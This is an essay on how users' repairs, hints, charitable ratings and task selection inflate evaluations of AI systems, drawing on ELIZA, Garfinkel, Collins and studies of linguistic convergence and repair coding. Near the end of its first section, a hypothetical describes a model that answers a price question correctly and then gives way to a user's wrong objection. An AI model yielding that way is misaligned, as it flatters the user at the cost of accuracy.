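# How people's help in conversation inflates judgments of AI competence, and how to measure it

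## What people do for a machine in conversation, and who gets the credit

People who talk to an AI system rarely stop at one request. They reword a question that went wrong, supply a fact they had left out, break a job into smaller ones, and read past small mistakes in the reply. People help each other in the same ways, which psychologists and sociologists have studied for decades. When an evaluator scores a system on its conversations with people, some of the credit for the score may belong to the people. Their contribution varies between evaluations and can be negative, because users also lead models into errors.

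Suppose a shopper sees a jacket for €80 after a 20 percent discount and asks a model what it cost before. The model adds 20 percent to €80 and wrongly answers €96. The shopper writes back that the discount came off the original price, so €80 is four fifths of it, and asks again. This time the model correctly answers €100, and the shopper gives the conversation five stars out of five.

The model scores 0 out of 1 on its first answer, 1 out of 1 on its final answer, and full marks on the shopper's rating. All three scores are accurate, but they support different claims. The first-answer score is evidence about the model alone, which got the sum wrong on this try when given only this wording. The final-answer score is evidence that this shopper and this model can find the price together. It is poor evidence that the model can work a percentage backwards, because the shopper did the hard step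 of seeing that €80 is four fifths of the price and left the model only a division. The rating is evidence that the shopper was content, but a shopper who had believed the wrong answer of €96 might have given five stars too.

### The terms

*Accommodation* is any change a speaker makes to suit a conversation partner, such as simpler wording, borrowed vocabulary or extra explanation. The shopper's second message is an example because it is longer and more explicit than the first. People also accommodate children, foreigners and colleagues, so accommodation alone does not show that a machine got special treatment.

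*Grounding* is the work two speakers do to establish that they understand each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) divide every contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence that they understood it. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On their account, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she understood it. People aim only for understanding "sufficient for current purposes".

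*Repair* is a turn that fixes a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding, such as "I meant Python, not JavaScript". Speakers prefer to repair their own words, and to do so without being prompted. Clark and Brennan explain both preferences by the total effort the two partners spend, which is usually lowest when the person who spoke makes the repair. So a user who rewords a failed request may just be doing what she would do with any partner, not making a special effort for the machine.

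*Scaffolding* is help that structures a task for the model, such as splitting it into steps or hinting at the next one. The remark about four fifths was scaffolding. If the shopper had written "sorry, I meant the price before the sale", that would have been repair, since it clarifies the question without giving away any of the answer. One message can do both. A scorer who wants to know what the model contributed has to separate them, because a hint makes the task easier, while clearing up an ambiguous request only restores the task the user had in mind.

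An evaluator might be trying to measure *unaided ability* or *joint performance*. Unaided ability is what a model achieves on fixed inputs, with no person reacting to its answers. The inputs may include a second message, such as "check your working", provided the evaluator sends it in every conversation, whatever the first answer was. Joint performance is what a person and a model achieve together.

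A model's first answer measures its unaided ability well only when the user's request was complete, so later answers should not all be dismissed as contaminated by the user's help. Clark and Brennan point out that speakers often say something they know is incomplete because finishing it with the partner's help takes less effort than perfecting it alone. A user may type a request to a model for the same reason. Scoring only the first reply then penalises the model for vagueness in the request that a human listener would have asked about.

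### Three routes to an inflated judgment

A *help effect* is an improvement in task results caused by what the user adds during the exchange. For example, someone asks a voice assistant for the song at the end of a film and gets the wrong track. They ask again, this time giving the singer and the title, and afterwards tell friends that the assistant can find anything.

A *leniency effect* raises ratings without improving results, because the judge reads the output charitably or excuses its failures. For example, a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise a letter from the landlord, and the summary gives the wrong deadline. The tenant already knows the deadline, so they overlook the error and rate the summary excellent.

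A *selection effect* occurs when a system's scores rise because people bring it only the tasks they expect it to handle. Someone who has learned that a phone assistant sets timers reliably but botches restaurant bookings will use it for timers, and after a month will report that it nearly always works.

The effects can add up in a single number, and a little arithmetic shows how. Write U(target) for the share of tasks a model solves unaided on the tasks a claim is about, and U(brought) for the same share on the tasks people actually bring. Write J(brought) for the share of brought tasks that person and model really solve together, and V(brought) for the share that the judge counts as solved. Then

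V(brought) − U(target) = [V(brought) − J(brought)] + [J(brought) − U(brought)] + [U(brought) − U(target)]

The brackets are leniency, help and selection, in that order. In an invented example, the model alone solves 40 percent of the target tasks and 60 percent of the tasks users bring. Users' help raises the second figure to 75 percent, and the judge passes 85 percent. The visible gap of 45 points then consists of 10 points of leniency, 15 of help and 20 of selection. Each bracket can also be negative: leniency if the judge is harsh, help if the user misleads the model, and selection if people use the system only for problems they have already failed to solve. An evaluator who has only V(brought) and U(target) can calculate the total gap but not the size of each part.

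One of the larger comparisons on record comes from the January edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. Anthropic (2026) estimated how long a task can get, in hours of human work, before Claude's success rate falls to half. The figure was about 3.5 hours in business traffic through the company's programming interface and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, where people mostly chat. The model in most of these conversations, from November 2025, was Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the fixed task set of METR, an independent evaluator, the figure for that model was 2 hours. Anthropic offers two reasons for the gap: users can help the model correct course by breaking a complex task into steps, and they select tasks they are more confident will work.

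Both reasons are plausible, and the report's summary gives no estimate of how much of the gap each explains. Chat users steer more than an automated business process does, which fits the idea that users' help raises the figure, but the business tasks were also typically harder. The grading may also have been lenient, since Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. The nearly tenfold difference between 2 hours and 19 shows how far a figure from real use can be from one based on fixed tasks, but it does not show that users' help accounts for the extra 17 hours.

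A later edition also suggests that the user affects the result. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses, even though they attempted higher-value tasks, and attributed this to habits and strategies those users had developed. That may be right, but people for whom the system worked badly may also have given up early and never become experienced users.

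### ELIZA and the speaker's contribution

People have been suspicious about who does the work in such conversations since the first chatbots. In January 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* described a program at MIT that conversed by typewriter. He explained fully how it worked so that readers would stop being impressed by it.

ELIZA scans a typed sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank. It then tries the templates attached to that keyword until one fits, cuts the sentence into pieces and reassembles them with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it matches "you" and "me", swaps the pronouns and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It copies the word "hate" unchanged and would treat any other verb the same way. If the sentence contains no keyword, the program prints something like "Please go on" or brings back a remark it stored earlier. The largest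 dictionary anyone had tried held about 50 keywords.

The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stresses that it is the speaker who makes this assumption and who then credits the partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. All of these, he writes, "are the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

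Clark and Brennan's account of grounding helps explain why ELIZA was so convincing. Between people, a relevant reply is usually excellent evidence that the listener understood, and Clark and Brennan count it among the most common kinds. ELIZA's templates produced replies that had the form of a relevant next turn, so users concluded that it had understood them, which is nearly always a safe conclusion with a human being.

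Speakers' charity has limits, and Weizenbaum writes that they will not defend the impression of being understood "against all odds". He adds that a reply that is hard to interpret may at first raise the speaker's opinion of the partner, because the speaker invents a clever reason for it. But as these excuses accumulate and start to contradict each other, the speaker's whole image of the partner may collapse at once. If he is right, an analyst could not correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating, because leniency could be largest for slightly odd output and vanish for very odd output.

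Weizenbaum's evidence for this is thin. He mentions that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but doesn't say how many. He suggests degrading the program step by step to find when subjects stop being convinced, and varying what they hear beforehand about their partner. He also separates the pleasantness of a conversation from the competence behind it. For him, the crucial test of understanding is whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, not whether it can keep a conversation going.

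### Garfinkel's experiments with trouble

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had been running relevant experiments for twenty years when he came to ELIZA. He founded ethnomethodology, the study of how ordinary people make sense of social situations. In the late 1950s he invited people to try what he presented as an alternative to psychotherapy. They used a microphone to ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem, and reflected aloud after each reply. The replies were random, but people took them as answers. When a reply was puzzling, they asked another question to find out what the counsellor had in mind, or waited for a later reply to make sense of it.

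Garfinkel worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, and in 1969 with LYRIC, a teaching program at the University of California, Los Angeles, that he and his student William Korn adapted for conversation. He concluded that the programs worked by exploiting their users' ordinary sense-making. At a recorded meeting in March 1968, he compared the exchange to a violin duet in which ELIZA supplies one half, and nobody can tell what that half amounts to until the other violinist plays. In his view, anyone who enters a conversation takes on obligations, such as treating the partner as competent until the partner shows otherwise and letting an odd remark pass in case it becomes clear later. A program that keeps producing turns benefits when users meet these obligations, even though it meets none itself.

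Korn deliberately disrupted conversations to expose this hidden work. One of his scripts answered "Your what?" whenever the user typed "my", so a person who confessed to problems with their mother got a ridiculous reply. Other scripts shuffled the program's responses at random. In one LYRIC run, Korn typed the lyrics of a Beatles song until the program excused itself and returned control to its supervisor. Several runs ended with the message "MACHINE DOWN".

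Garfinkel published none of this. The surviving records are a grant proposal, tapes of meetings and printouts of fifteen LYRIC runs. The runs probably stopped for lack of money. He and Korn did the typing themselves and were trying to break the program, so the runs are weak evidence of how a trusting user behaves. His conclusion rests mainly on the yes-or-no experiments, which used no computer, only a supposed counsellor whose replies were random.

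In a note on one printout, Garfinkel distinguished the finished text of a conversation from the conversation as someone experiences it, without knowing what comes next. A transcript preserves the rewording a user typed, but not any other readings she tried before settling on one that made the reply sensible. Evaluators who count the help visible in logs are therefore measuring only the minimum a user contributed.

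### Repair that nobody notices

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, makes the argument about credit most directly in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* (2021). He notes that listeners use context to fill in the gaps in mumbled speech, mostly without asking the speaker to repeat it, and that they do the same for machines. His example is a pocket calculator. A man who is 69 inches tall multiplies by 2.54 and gets 175.26. A person's height in centimetres isn't stable to two decimal places, because it changes slightly with each breath, so the man reports 175. He then thinks the calculator is much better at arithmetic than he is. Collins says he can think this because "we continually repair its mistakes without noticing".

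Whether 175.26 is a mistake depends on which ability the user credits to the machine. A defender of the calculator will reply that the man asked for a product and got the correct one, but for Collins, being good at arithmetic includes knowing how far to round when talking about people's height. A user who says only that calculators multiply accurately isn't overrating them, while one who says they do sums as a sensible person would is giving them credit for the rounding. Under the definitions above, the man's silent rounding counts as joint performance if the score is the height written on a form, because it improves the result. If the score is his opinion of the calculator, the rounding contributes to a leniency effect.

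The second half of Collins's argument is that people repair the output of machines, but machines cannot repair the damaged, context-dependent speech of people. He ranks systems by this asymmetry. He calls a device that does a human job only because people repair its output an "asymmetrical prosthesis", and thinks something at that level, such as ELIZA, might pass an easy imitation test. A demanding test would check whether the machine can cope with broken speech. The claim about what machines cannot do is now less secure. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that language models come nearer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, and admits he is behind on the technical developments. The claim that people repair machine output still holds, because it concerns what listeners do.

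An anecdote in the later paper shows how the same habit can mislead a user who cannot check the answer. Collins asked an early ChatGPT who he was and received a confidently worded list of six books attributed to him. One had a faulty title and date, one did not exist as far as he could tell, and two were altered titles of books by other people. He caught the errors because they were about him, but a stranger would by default have accepted the well-formed answer.

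### Deluded users or competent ones

All three men thought that users supply much of what they admire in the machine, but they differed over what to call it. In a 1976 book Weizenbaum wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" after very short exposure to his program, and later writers named this the ELIZA effect. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a conversation with the chatbot LaMDA as evidence that it was sentient, and commentators made the same diagnosis, attributing his claim to a misunderstanding of the technology. Garfinkel rejected that diagnosis. He thought the users were competent people doing the same work that makes any conversation meaningful, and that the exchange they produced with ELIZA was real. He left open whether the program was intelligent.

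An evaluator has to decide how much of a result to credit to the model, and the two descriptions suggest different remedies for inflated judgments. If the inflation comes from a false belief about the machine, telling raters how it works should bring the ratings down. If it comes from the ordinary conduct of conversation, well-informed raters will still read charitably and reword failed requests, so the evaluator will have to control or record what the human side does. Some of Weizenbaum's office workers knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted time alone with it, which favours Garfinkel's description. But wanting to confide in a program is different from overrating its ability, and nobody measured whether they overrated it. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper is also closer to Garfinkel than the word "delusional" suggests, since it notes that the sense of being understood may be illusory between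 people too.

Each evaluation has to test whether users inflated its scores. Users may give a model unwitting cues, as questioners did with Clever Hans, the supposedly calculating horse, but in some user studies people with a model did worse than the model alone. The shopper in the jacket example could also lower the score. If the model correctly answers €100 at once, the shopper may object, sure that one simply adds the discount back on, and the model may give way and say €96. The first answer then scores 1 and the final answer 0, though the shopper, pleased to have won the argument, may still give five stars. An evaluator who assumed that users always help, and so marked down every conversational result, would penalise this model twice for its user's mistake.

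## Measuring how people change their wording for a machine

Transcripts show when users change their wording, though not when they read a reply charitably, and researchers have counted these changes in wording for years. Counting them only in conversations with machines proves little, because people also borrow each other's wording. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, describe an experiment in which two researchers telephoned Dutch shopkeepers. When the caller asked "At what time does your shop close?", the shopkeepers tended to say "At 5 o'clock". When the caller left out the "at", they tended to leave it out too. A chatbot user who picks up the model's phrasing may only be doing what the shopkeepers did.

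### The comparison group

To find out whether people speak differently to a model than to a person, a researcher needs to compare conversations of both kinds on the same task, in the same medium and with messages of about the same length. The cleanest design keeps the partner the same and changes only what participants are told about it. In *Syntactic alignment between computers and people*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues let participants believe they were playing a dialogue game with either a person or a computer. A computer program played the partner in both cases, so a difference in the participants' wording would have to come from what they believed.

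That design can't show how people respond to a real model, which differs from a person in what it says as well as in its label. Testing that requires keeping the task fixed and letting the partner's words vary. In an experiment from *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), participants played the same picture-description game with another person or with GPT-5. Pairs of people overlapped more in wording and were more accurate. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, the same language learners spoke with a human partner and an AI partner, which removes differences between speakers. The learners echoed the AI's sentence structures more, even after the researchers adjusted for how much the AI talked. These two well-matched comparisons had opposite results, one for word overlap in a game and the other for grammar in language practice.

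### The convergence formula

Much of the work on large collections of chats uses a formula that gives each speaker a separate score. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, takes it from a 2011 paper by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee. For a feature t, such as the presence of a negation like "not", the convergence of speaker B towards speaker A is

Conv(B → A, t) = P(B uses t, given that A has just used t) − P(B uses t)

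Suppose 30 percent of all a user's replies contain a negation, and 38 percent do when the model's last message contained one. The user's score is 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08. A score of zero means the user's rate is the same whether or not the model has just used the feature, and a negative score means the user is less likely to use it after the model has. Swapping the roles gives the model's score towards the user.

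The subtraction removes the user's general fondness for a word, but it has an awkward side effect. The overall rate mixes replies to messages that contain t with replies to messages that don't, and a little algebra turns the formula into

Conv(B → A, t) = P(A does not use t) × [P(B uses t after A used it) − P(B uses t after A did not)]

If the model in the example uses a negation in 60 percent of its messages, the user must be using one in 18 percent of replies to messages without one, and the score is 0.4 × (0.38 − 0.18) = 0.08, as before. If the model then writes longer messages, so that 95 percent of them contain a negation, and the user responds exactly as before, the score drops to 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 because the model hardly ever leaves negations out. The formula assumes messages of similar length, as Bhatt and Rios (2021) note in *Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic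 Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions*, but chatbots usually write far more than their users do.

### Convergence in ChatGPT conversations

Blevins applied the formula to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. Blevins scored function words, which are the pronouns, articles, prepositions and other small words that people choose largely without thinking, and the 100 most frequent nouns, limited where possible to nouns with a synonym so that using one involved a choice. For comparison, Blevins also scored two collections of English conversations between people. These were DailyDialog, which contains everyday conversations written by learners of English, and a set of technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The English scores were as follows.

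| Speaker | Function words (mean) | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in WildChat | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users in WildChat | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| DailyDialog speakers | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| Ubuntu, person asking | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| Ubuntu, person helping | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

On function words, users' convergence scores fall within the human-to-human range, while the model scores about twice as high as its users. On nouns, the model scores more than three times as high. The model also converges more than its users in the other seven languages. Blevins concludes that people accommodate language models no differently than they would another person, but the evidence supports this only for English because all the human baselines are in English. Users' convergence does not consistently rise or fall as their conversations go on.

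Users match human conversation less closely than the function-word average suggests. Their noun score is slightly above the human range, and their negation score is far above it. Blevins suggests that the model's own heavy copying of negations may be raising the users' score. Message length is another possible reason for the mismatch. Based on the corpus totals, an English WildChat conversation averages about 2,560 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 130 in DailyDialog, over a similar number of turns. A long ChatGPT reply will contain nearly every class of function word, which pushes users' scores on those classes towards zero, but it can easily lack a particular noun. The function-word average may therefore understate how much users converge. However, the model did most of the measured adapting, so the understatement would have to be large for users to have adapted as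 much as the model.

### Terse customers and a friendly chatbot

Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human service agents with messages to chatbots, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness, 5.3 percent higher for grammar and 1.4 percent higher for variety of vocabulary. Informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity did not differ detectably. Zhang and Yu also describe the chatbot messages as shorter, but give no figure for length. They used existing chats, so the customers who reached a chatbot may have had different problems from those who reached a person.

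*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment on whether a chatbot's manner affects how its users write. In the experiment, 312 people used NAVI, a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, to find an embassy on a map. About half got a warm, encouraging version and the rest a curt one. Users of the warm version did not write longer messages, and the researchers found no evidence that users' style or positive vocabulary moved towards that of the version they used. In a finer count, they did find correlations between NAVI's wording and the user's in 15 of 37 word categories, with numbers and work vocabulary among the strongest. The task may account for part of this, since anyone following directions to walk four blocks west is likely to mention numbers. The experiment had no human partner, so it can't show whether people adapt less to a chatbot than to a person.

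These findings are compatible because "accommodation" covers more than one quantity. Suppose a customer writes "please" in 40 percent of messages to human agents and 20 percent of messages to chatbots. Just after the partner has written "please", each rate rises by 8 points, to 48 and 28 percent. Zhang and Yu's method would show that the customer is much less polite to chatbots, while Blevins's formula would give 0.08 in both settings and show no difference. A response that small, in a short conversation about a map, might not show up in the averages that Derner and colleagues compared. So a user can write more bluntly to chatbots in general, still echo a chatbot's last message about as much as a person's, and write almost the same way to a curt chatbot as to a warm one.

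The NAVI experiment also shows how much a user can contribute without converging. NAVI gave some clues, such as which church was the right one, only if the user asked. Participants who found the embassy sent 1.83 more messages on average than those who did not. The warm version's users succeeded more often than the curt version's, at 76 percent against 62 percent, but tone may not explain the whole gap, because the curt version was also instructed not to suggest any follow-up. A third group of 158 people, who got written directions that included the clues, did better than the users of either version. Derner and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of holding a conversation. Another likely reason is that these people didn't have to know which questions to ask.

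### Capable and incapable computers

Older experiments had suggested that people would converge with machines more than Blevins found. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments in which participants took turns with a partner, naming pictures and picking out the pictures the partner described. In such games, a picture has two acceptable names, such as "bus" and "coach", and researchers count how often the participant later uses the partner's choice. The partner's responses were all scripted. Participants repeated the partner's word more when they believed the partner was a computer, both in typing and in speech. They also repeated it more with computers presented as less capable than with those presented as more capable.

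The 2010 review by Branigan and colleagues gives three reasons why people might converge. Hearing a word makes it easier to produce, whatever the speaker believes about the partner. Repeating a partner's words can also show liking for them or make them like the speaker. Finally, a speaker may choose a word because she has evidence that the partner knows it. For example, a computer that has said "coach" will presumably understand "coach". This last reason best explains why people copied the least capable computers most. Choosing words for this reason could produce a real help effect with a program of limited vocabulary, because it would make the request easier to understand. But the evidence from that period was mixed. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes spoken experiments in which people converged with computers and with humans to the same degree, in both grammar and word choice. They also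 converged equally with a robotic voice and a more human one, though people had rated the robotic voice less competent.

Bhatt and Rios used the same formula as Blevins on chatbots built before ChatGPT and also found that people aligned differently with bots than with other people, especially in their use of pronouns. Part of the reason was that the bots made no sense. In one conversation, a bot asked about hair colour, which the two had already discussed. The human replied that it was black, and the bot answered "I know the feeling". The human then wrote only "What?", which did not repeat the bot's "I". Other users were questioning the bot, for example by asking whether it was a robot, which also changes the pronouns people use.

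The 2011 experiments and the chatbot study therefore reach different results about weak machines. In the experiments, the computer only had a reputation for being weak, and its scripted lines always fitted the game, so borrowing its words was a sensible precaution. The bots that Bhatt and Rios studied actually failed, and a user who can't follow the conversation has little to converge on. An evaluator who finds low convergence in a log should check for breakdowns before concluding that the users made no effort.

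The general tendency to copy machines more than people has mostly disappeared with fluent models. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, argue that it should weaken because it depended on a belief that computers are poor at language, and few people now believe that of a chatbot. They cite Blevins's results and a spoken experiment by Li (2025), in which people copied sentence structures less when they believed that the same partner was artificial. Dunn and Cai (2025), in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, ran three experiments with partners labelled as human or computer. In one of them, people gave the "computer" more unnecessary detail, such as "the blue square" when the screen showed only one square. Wu and Cai report that the label did not detectably change how far people copied the partner's own level of detail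 in any of the three experiments.

The language learners who echoed their AI partner more are an exception. None of these newer studies uses a modern model to repeat the comparison between a capable and an incapable computer, so the belief effect may still appear when people think a system is weak. An evaluator who introduces a model to testers as an early prototype could bring the old behaviour back.

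### Misleading scores

Human baselines vary a good deal. The DailyDialog score for function words is 0.036 and the Ubuntu scores are about 0.02, a wider gap than the one between DailyDialog speakers and ChatGPT users. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared real replies with lines drawn at random from the same collection. Real replies matched the preceding turn better than random lines did on eight of nine classes of function word in radio interviews, but on only one in film scripts. The choice of human conversations for comparison could therefore make chatbot users look unusually accommodating or unusually reserved.

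A measure of how much users copy a model can also pick up the model's copying of its users. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) compared each user message in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o to the model message just before it and to a random model message from another conversation. Users' function words were more similar to those in the preceding message, by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the model has already picked up a user's style, its message will resemble the user's next one even if the user changes nothing. The model's extra similarity to its own user was larger, at 0.068. Chen and colleagues did find that users gradually moved towards the model in their use of "I" and "you", but in no other kind of function word. Some of that shift may not be specific to talking with a model, because people also said "I" less and less in the telephone calls used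 as a human baseline. The researchers caution against reading much into this comparison, since users' chat messages averaged 324 tokens and telephone turns averaged 18.

Convergence in wording is also a poor guide to whether two speakers are starting to talk about the same subject. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, an August 2026 conference paper on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports convergence in meaning at about 77 percent but divergence in wording at about 57 percent. As in WildChat, the AI adapted more than the person did.

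The logs are also getting old. Blevins's conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues' were with GPT-4o. Much stronger models now exist, and users have had time to change their habits and their opinion of what a chatbot can follow. For instance, if they write longer prompts for better models, a convergence score from 2023 will not show it.

The most serious mistake for an evaluator would be to treat any change of style as help. Zhang and Yu tested whether the blunter style of customers' messages to chatbots affected how accurately a model identified what each customer wanted. They trained the model on messages to human agents, then had Claude rewrite the chatbot messages in the style of that training data. Accuracy fell by 1.9 percent. The rewriting may have blurred useful cues, so this doesn't prove that bluntness helps, but there is no sign that the customers' missing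 courtesy had lowered accuracy. Training the model on a mixture of styles raised accuracy by 2.9 percent, but the developers made that improvement, not the customers.

People can also help a model without changing the convergence score. The shopper's hint about the price of the jacket borrowed no wording from the model's wrong answer. To detect this help, an evaluator has to look at what a message does in the conversation, for example by counting how many misunderstandings each side repairs.

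## Counting who repairs misunderstandings

To count repairs, a coder reads each message and decides how it relates to the one before it. "Can you make it shorter?" is a new request if the user had asked for a summary, but a correction if they had asked for a single sentence. Coders therefore need the whole conversation up to that point, and definitions written before they start counting.

### The coding scheme

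*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. An evaluator can adopt five of its categories almost unchanged.

| Act | What the speaker does |
|---|---|
| Repair | Corrects the partner's misunderstanding |
| Reformulation | Restates an earlier request, with the same meaning, because the reply missed it |
| Restart | Opens a new session by repairing or reformulating a request made in the past 30 minutes |
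| Clarification | Asks what the partner meant, or clears up an ambiguity |
| Follow-up | Accepts a reply and asks for something further |

Repairs, reformulations and restarts all signal trouble. Follow-ups are a sign that the conversation is going well, so a long conversation isn't necessarily a troubled one. The scheme has no category for scaffolding, so coders should mark it separately. Otherwise the shopper's hint about the jacket's price would count only as a repair.

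At least two people should label the same random sample, without knowing whether the partner was a model or a person, and then check how far they agree. Raw agreement is flattering when an act is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 messages as repairs and give the same label to 90 of the 100. Coders who each picked 10 messages at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, removes this chance agreement:

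κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. These coders agree on only five repairs, so they should discuss their disagreements, tighten the definitions and label a fresh sample. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) has a helpful format for such definitions, giving each category observable signs, reasons to exclude a case and a test to distinguish it from the category it most resembles.

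A language model can label the remaining conversations, with the definitions and a few worked examples in its prompt. The evaluator then compares its labels with hand-made ones. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are repairs) with recall (the share of real repairs that the labeller flags). A good F1 doesn't make the resulting count accurate, but a simple correction helps. If the labeller catches a share r of real repairs and wrongly flags a share f of other messages, then

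true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

If r is 80 percent, f is 2 percent, and the labeller flags 5 percent of the messages in a log, then about 3.8 percent of the messages are repairs. An evaluator needs many test repairs to estimate r well. A labeller that catches 8 of 10 could have a true recall between about 44 and 97 percent, while catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to between about 71 and 87 percent.

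### A coded example

Suppose a user gives a model a pancake recipe for four people, with 200 g of flour, 300 ml of milk and 2 eggs, and asks for the amounts for ten.

| The model's reply | What the user does next | Code for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles everything, to 400 g, 600 ml and 4 eggs | Objects that this feeds eight, not ten | Repair |
| Gives the right amounts (500 g, 750 ml, 5 eggs) and adds that the batter should rest | Asks what "rest" means | Clarification |
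| Explains that it should stand for half an hour | Asks whether it will keep overnight | Follow-up |
| Answers that it will, in the fridge | Objects that the recipe has eggs in it, which one guest can't eat | Repair |
| Asks whether the guest can have milk | Answers yes | None (ordinary next turn) |
| Replaces the eggs with mashed banana | Leaves, and 20 minutes later asks for ten eggless portions in a new session | Restart |

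The restart is the only sign that the banana version was no good. An evaluator who scored each session separately might count the eggless recipe in the first as a success, and a good answer in the second as a success on the first attempt. Linking a user's sessions prevents both mistakes.

### Model errors and incomplete requests

Both of the user's repairs reject a reply, but only the objection about eight people compensated for a weakness in the model, because the request was for ten. Nothing in the request ruled out eggs, so the model had no reason to leave them out.

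It is sometimes hard to decide what caused a misunderstanding. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) told ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke". ChatGPT replied as if the violin had broken. In one version of the conversation, they replied that they meant the bottle. A coder could blame the sentence for being ambiguous, or the model for choosing one reading without asking.

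One workable test is to show several readers only the original request and ask what reply it calls for. If they agree and the model gave a different reply, the user was fixing a model error. If they agree and the model gave that reply, the user either changed their mind or was mistaken. If they disagree, or say they would need to ask a question, the user was completing the request. Readers would probably disagree about the violin example.

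Shaikh and colleagues regard a model's failure to ask as a shortcoming in itself. That view has some merit, and training on people's preferences may discourage questions. But a question takes up a turn, and the user can fix a wrong guess about a broken bottle with one short correction. When a wrong guess would do serious harm, as with a medical dose or a deleted file, the model should clearly have asked. Evaluators should therefore count corrections of incomplete requests separately and note whether the model asked, guessed or covered several readings.

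Sometimes a misunderstanding disappears without any repair. In another version of the violin conversation, the user ignored the mistake and mentioned being left with pieces of glass. ChatGPT switched to advice about a broken bottle without acknowledging the change. The user's extra detail had resolved the misunderstanding, but a coder looking for corrections would find none.

### Repairs towards models and towards a human assistant

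Shaikh and colleagues applied their scheme to three sets of English conversations. They used 55,344 ChatGPT dialogues from WildChat, 13,100 dialogues from Bing Chat (a commercial service that also ran on OpenAI models), and 490 from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. In all three sets, the number of messages is exactly twice the number of dialogues, so the "dialogues" may be pairs of messages.

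GPT-4o-mini did the labelling. Three of the researchers checked it by labelling 30 conversations by hand, ten from each set. Their agreement with each other averaged a kappa of 0.71. The model's macro F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for each act, was 0.75 against the labels they agreed on. The check covered 108 messages, of which only 10 were repairs, 11 were reformulations and 7 were clarifications. The model scored 0.67 on clarifications, one of its two lowest scores.

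The results, as percentages of each side's turns, were as follows.

| Act | Conversations with models | Conversations with a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Repair by user | 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Reformulation by user | 18 | 3 or 4 |
| Clarification by user | 6 | 3 |
| Clarification by assistant | 2 | 2 |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45 | 5 |

The published text gives the two figures for models the other way round, with reformulation at 5 percent and repair at 18. This is almost certainly a slip, because in the same passage Shaikh and colleagues write that 10.7 percent of WildChat sessions were restarts and that this exceeds the rate of repair, which is true only if repair is 5 percent. Shaikh's lecture slides in *Human-AI Grounding* also put repair at 5 percent, with reformulation at 20. The text lists the MultiWOZ figures in the same order and may have swapped them too, so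 the table gives them as "3 or 4". Either way, the combined rate is 23 percent towards models and 7 percent towards the human assistant.

With the labels the right way round, people directly corrected models only slightly more often than they corrected a person, and the labeller was tested on so few repairs that this difference could easily be error. Almost all of the gap comes from reformulation, which is harder to interpret. By definition, a reformulation adds no new information, so if it works, the first wording already contained everything the model needed, and the rewording looks like compensation for the model. But the new wording may have worked only because the model got another try, and some users may have repeated a request because they wanted a second version of a text they liked. The conversations also differ in subject, since MultiWOZ is mostly about tasks such as booking hotels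 and trains. Shaikh and colleagues warn that such differences make direct comparison difficult.

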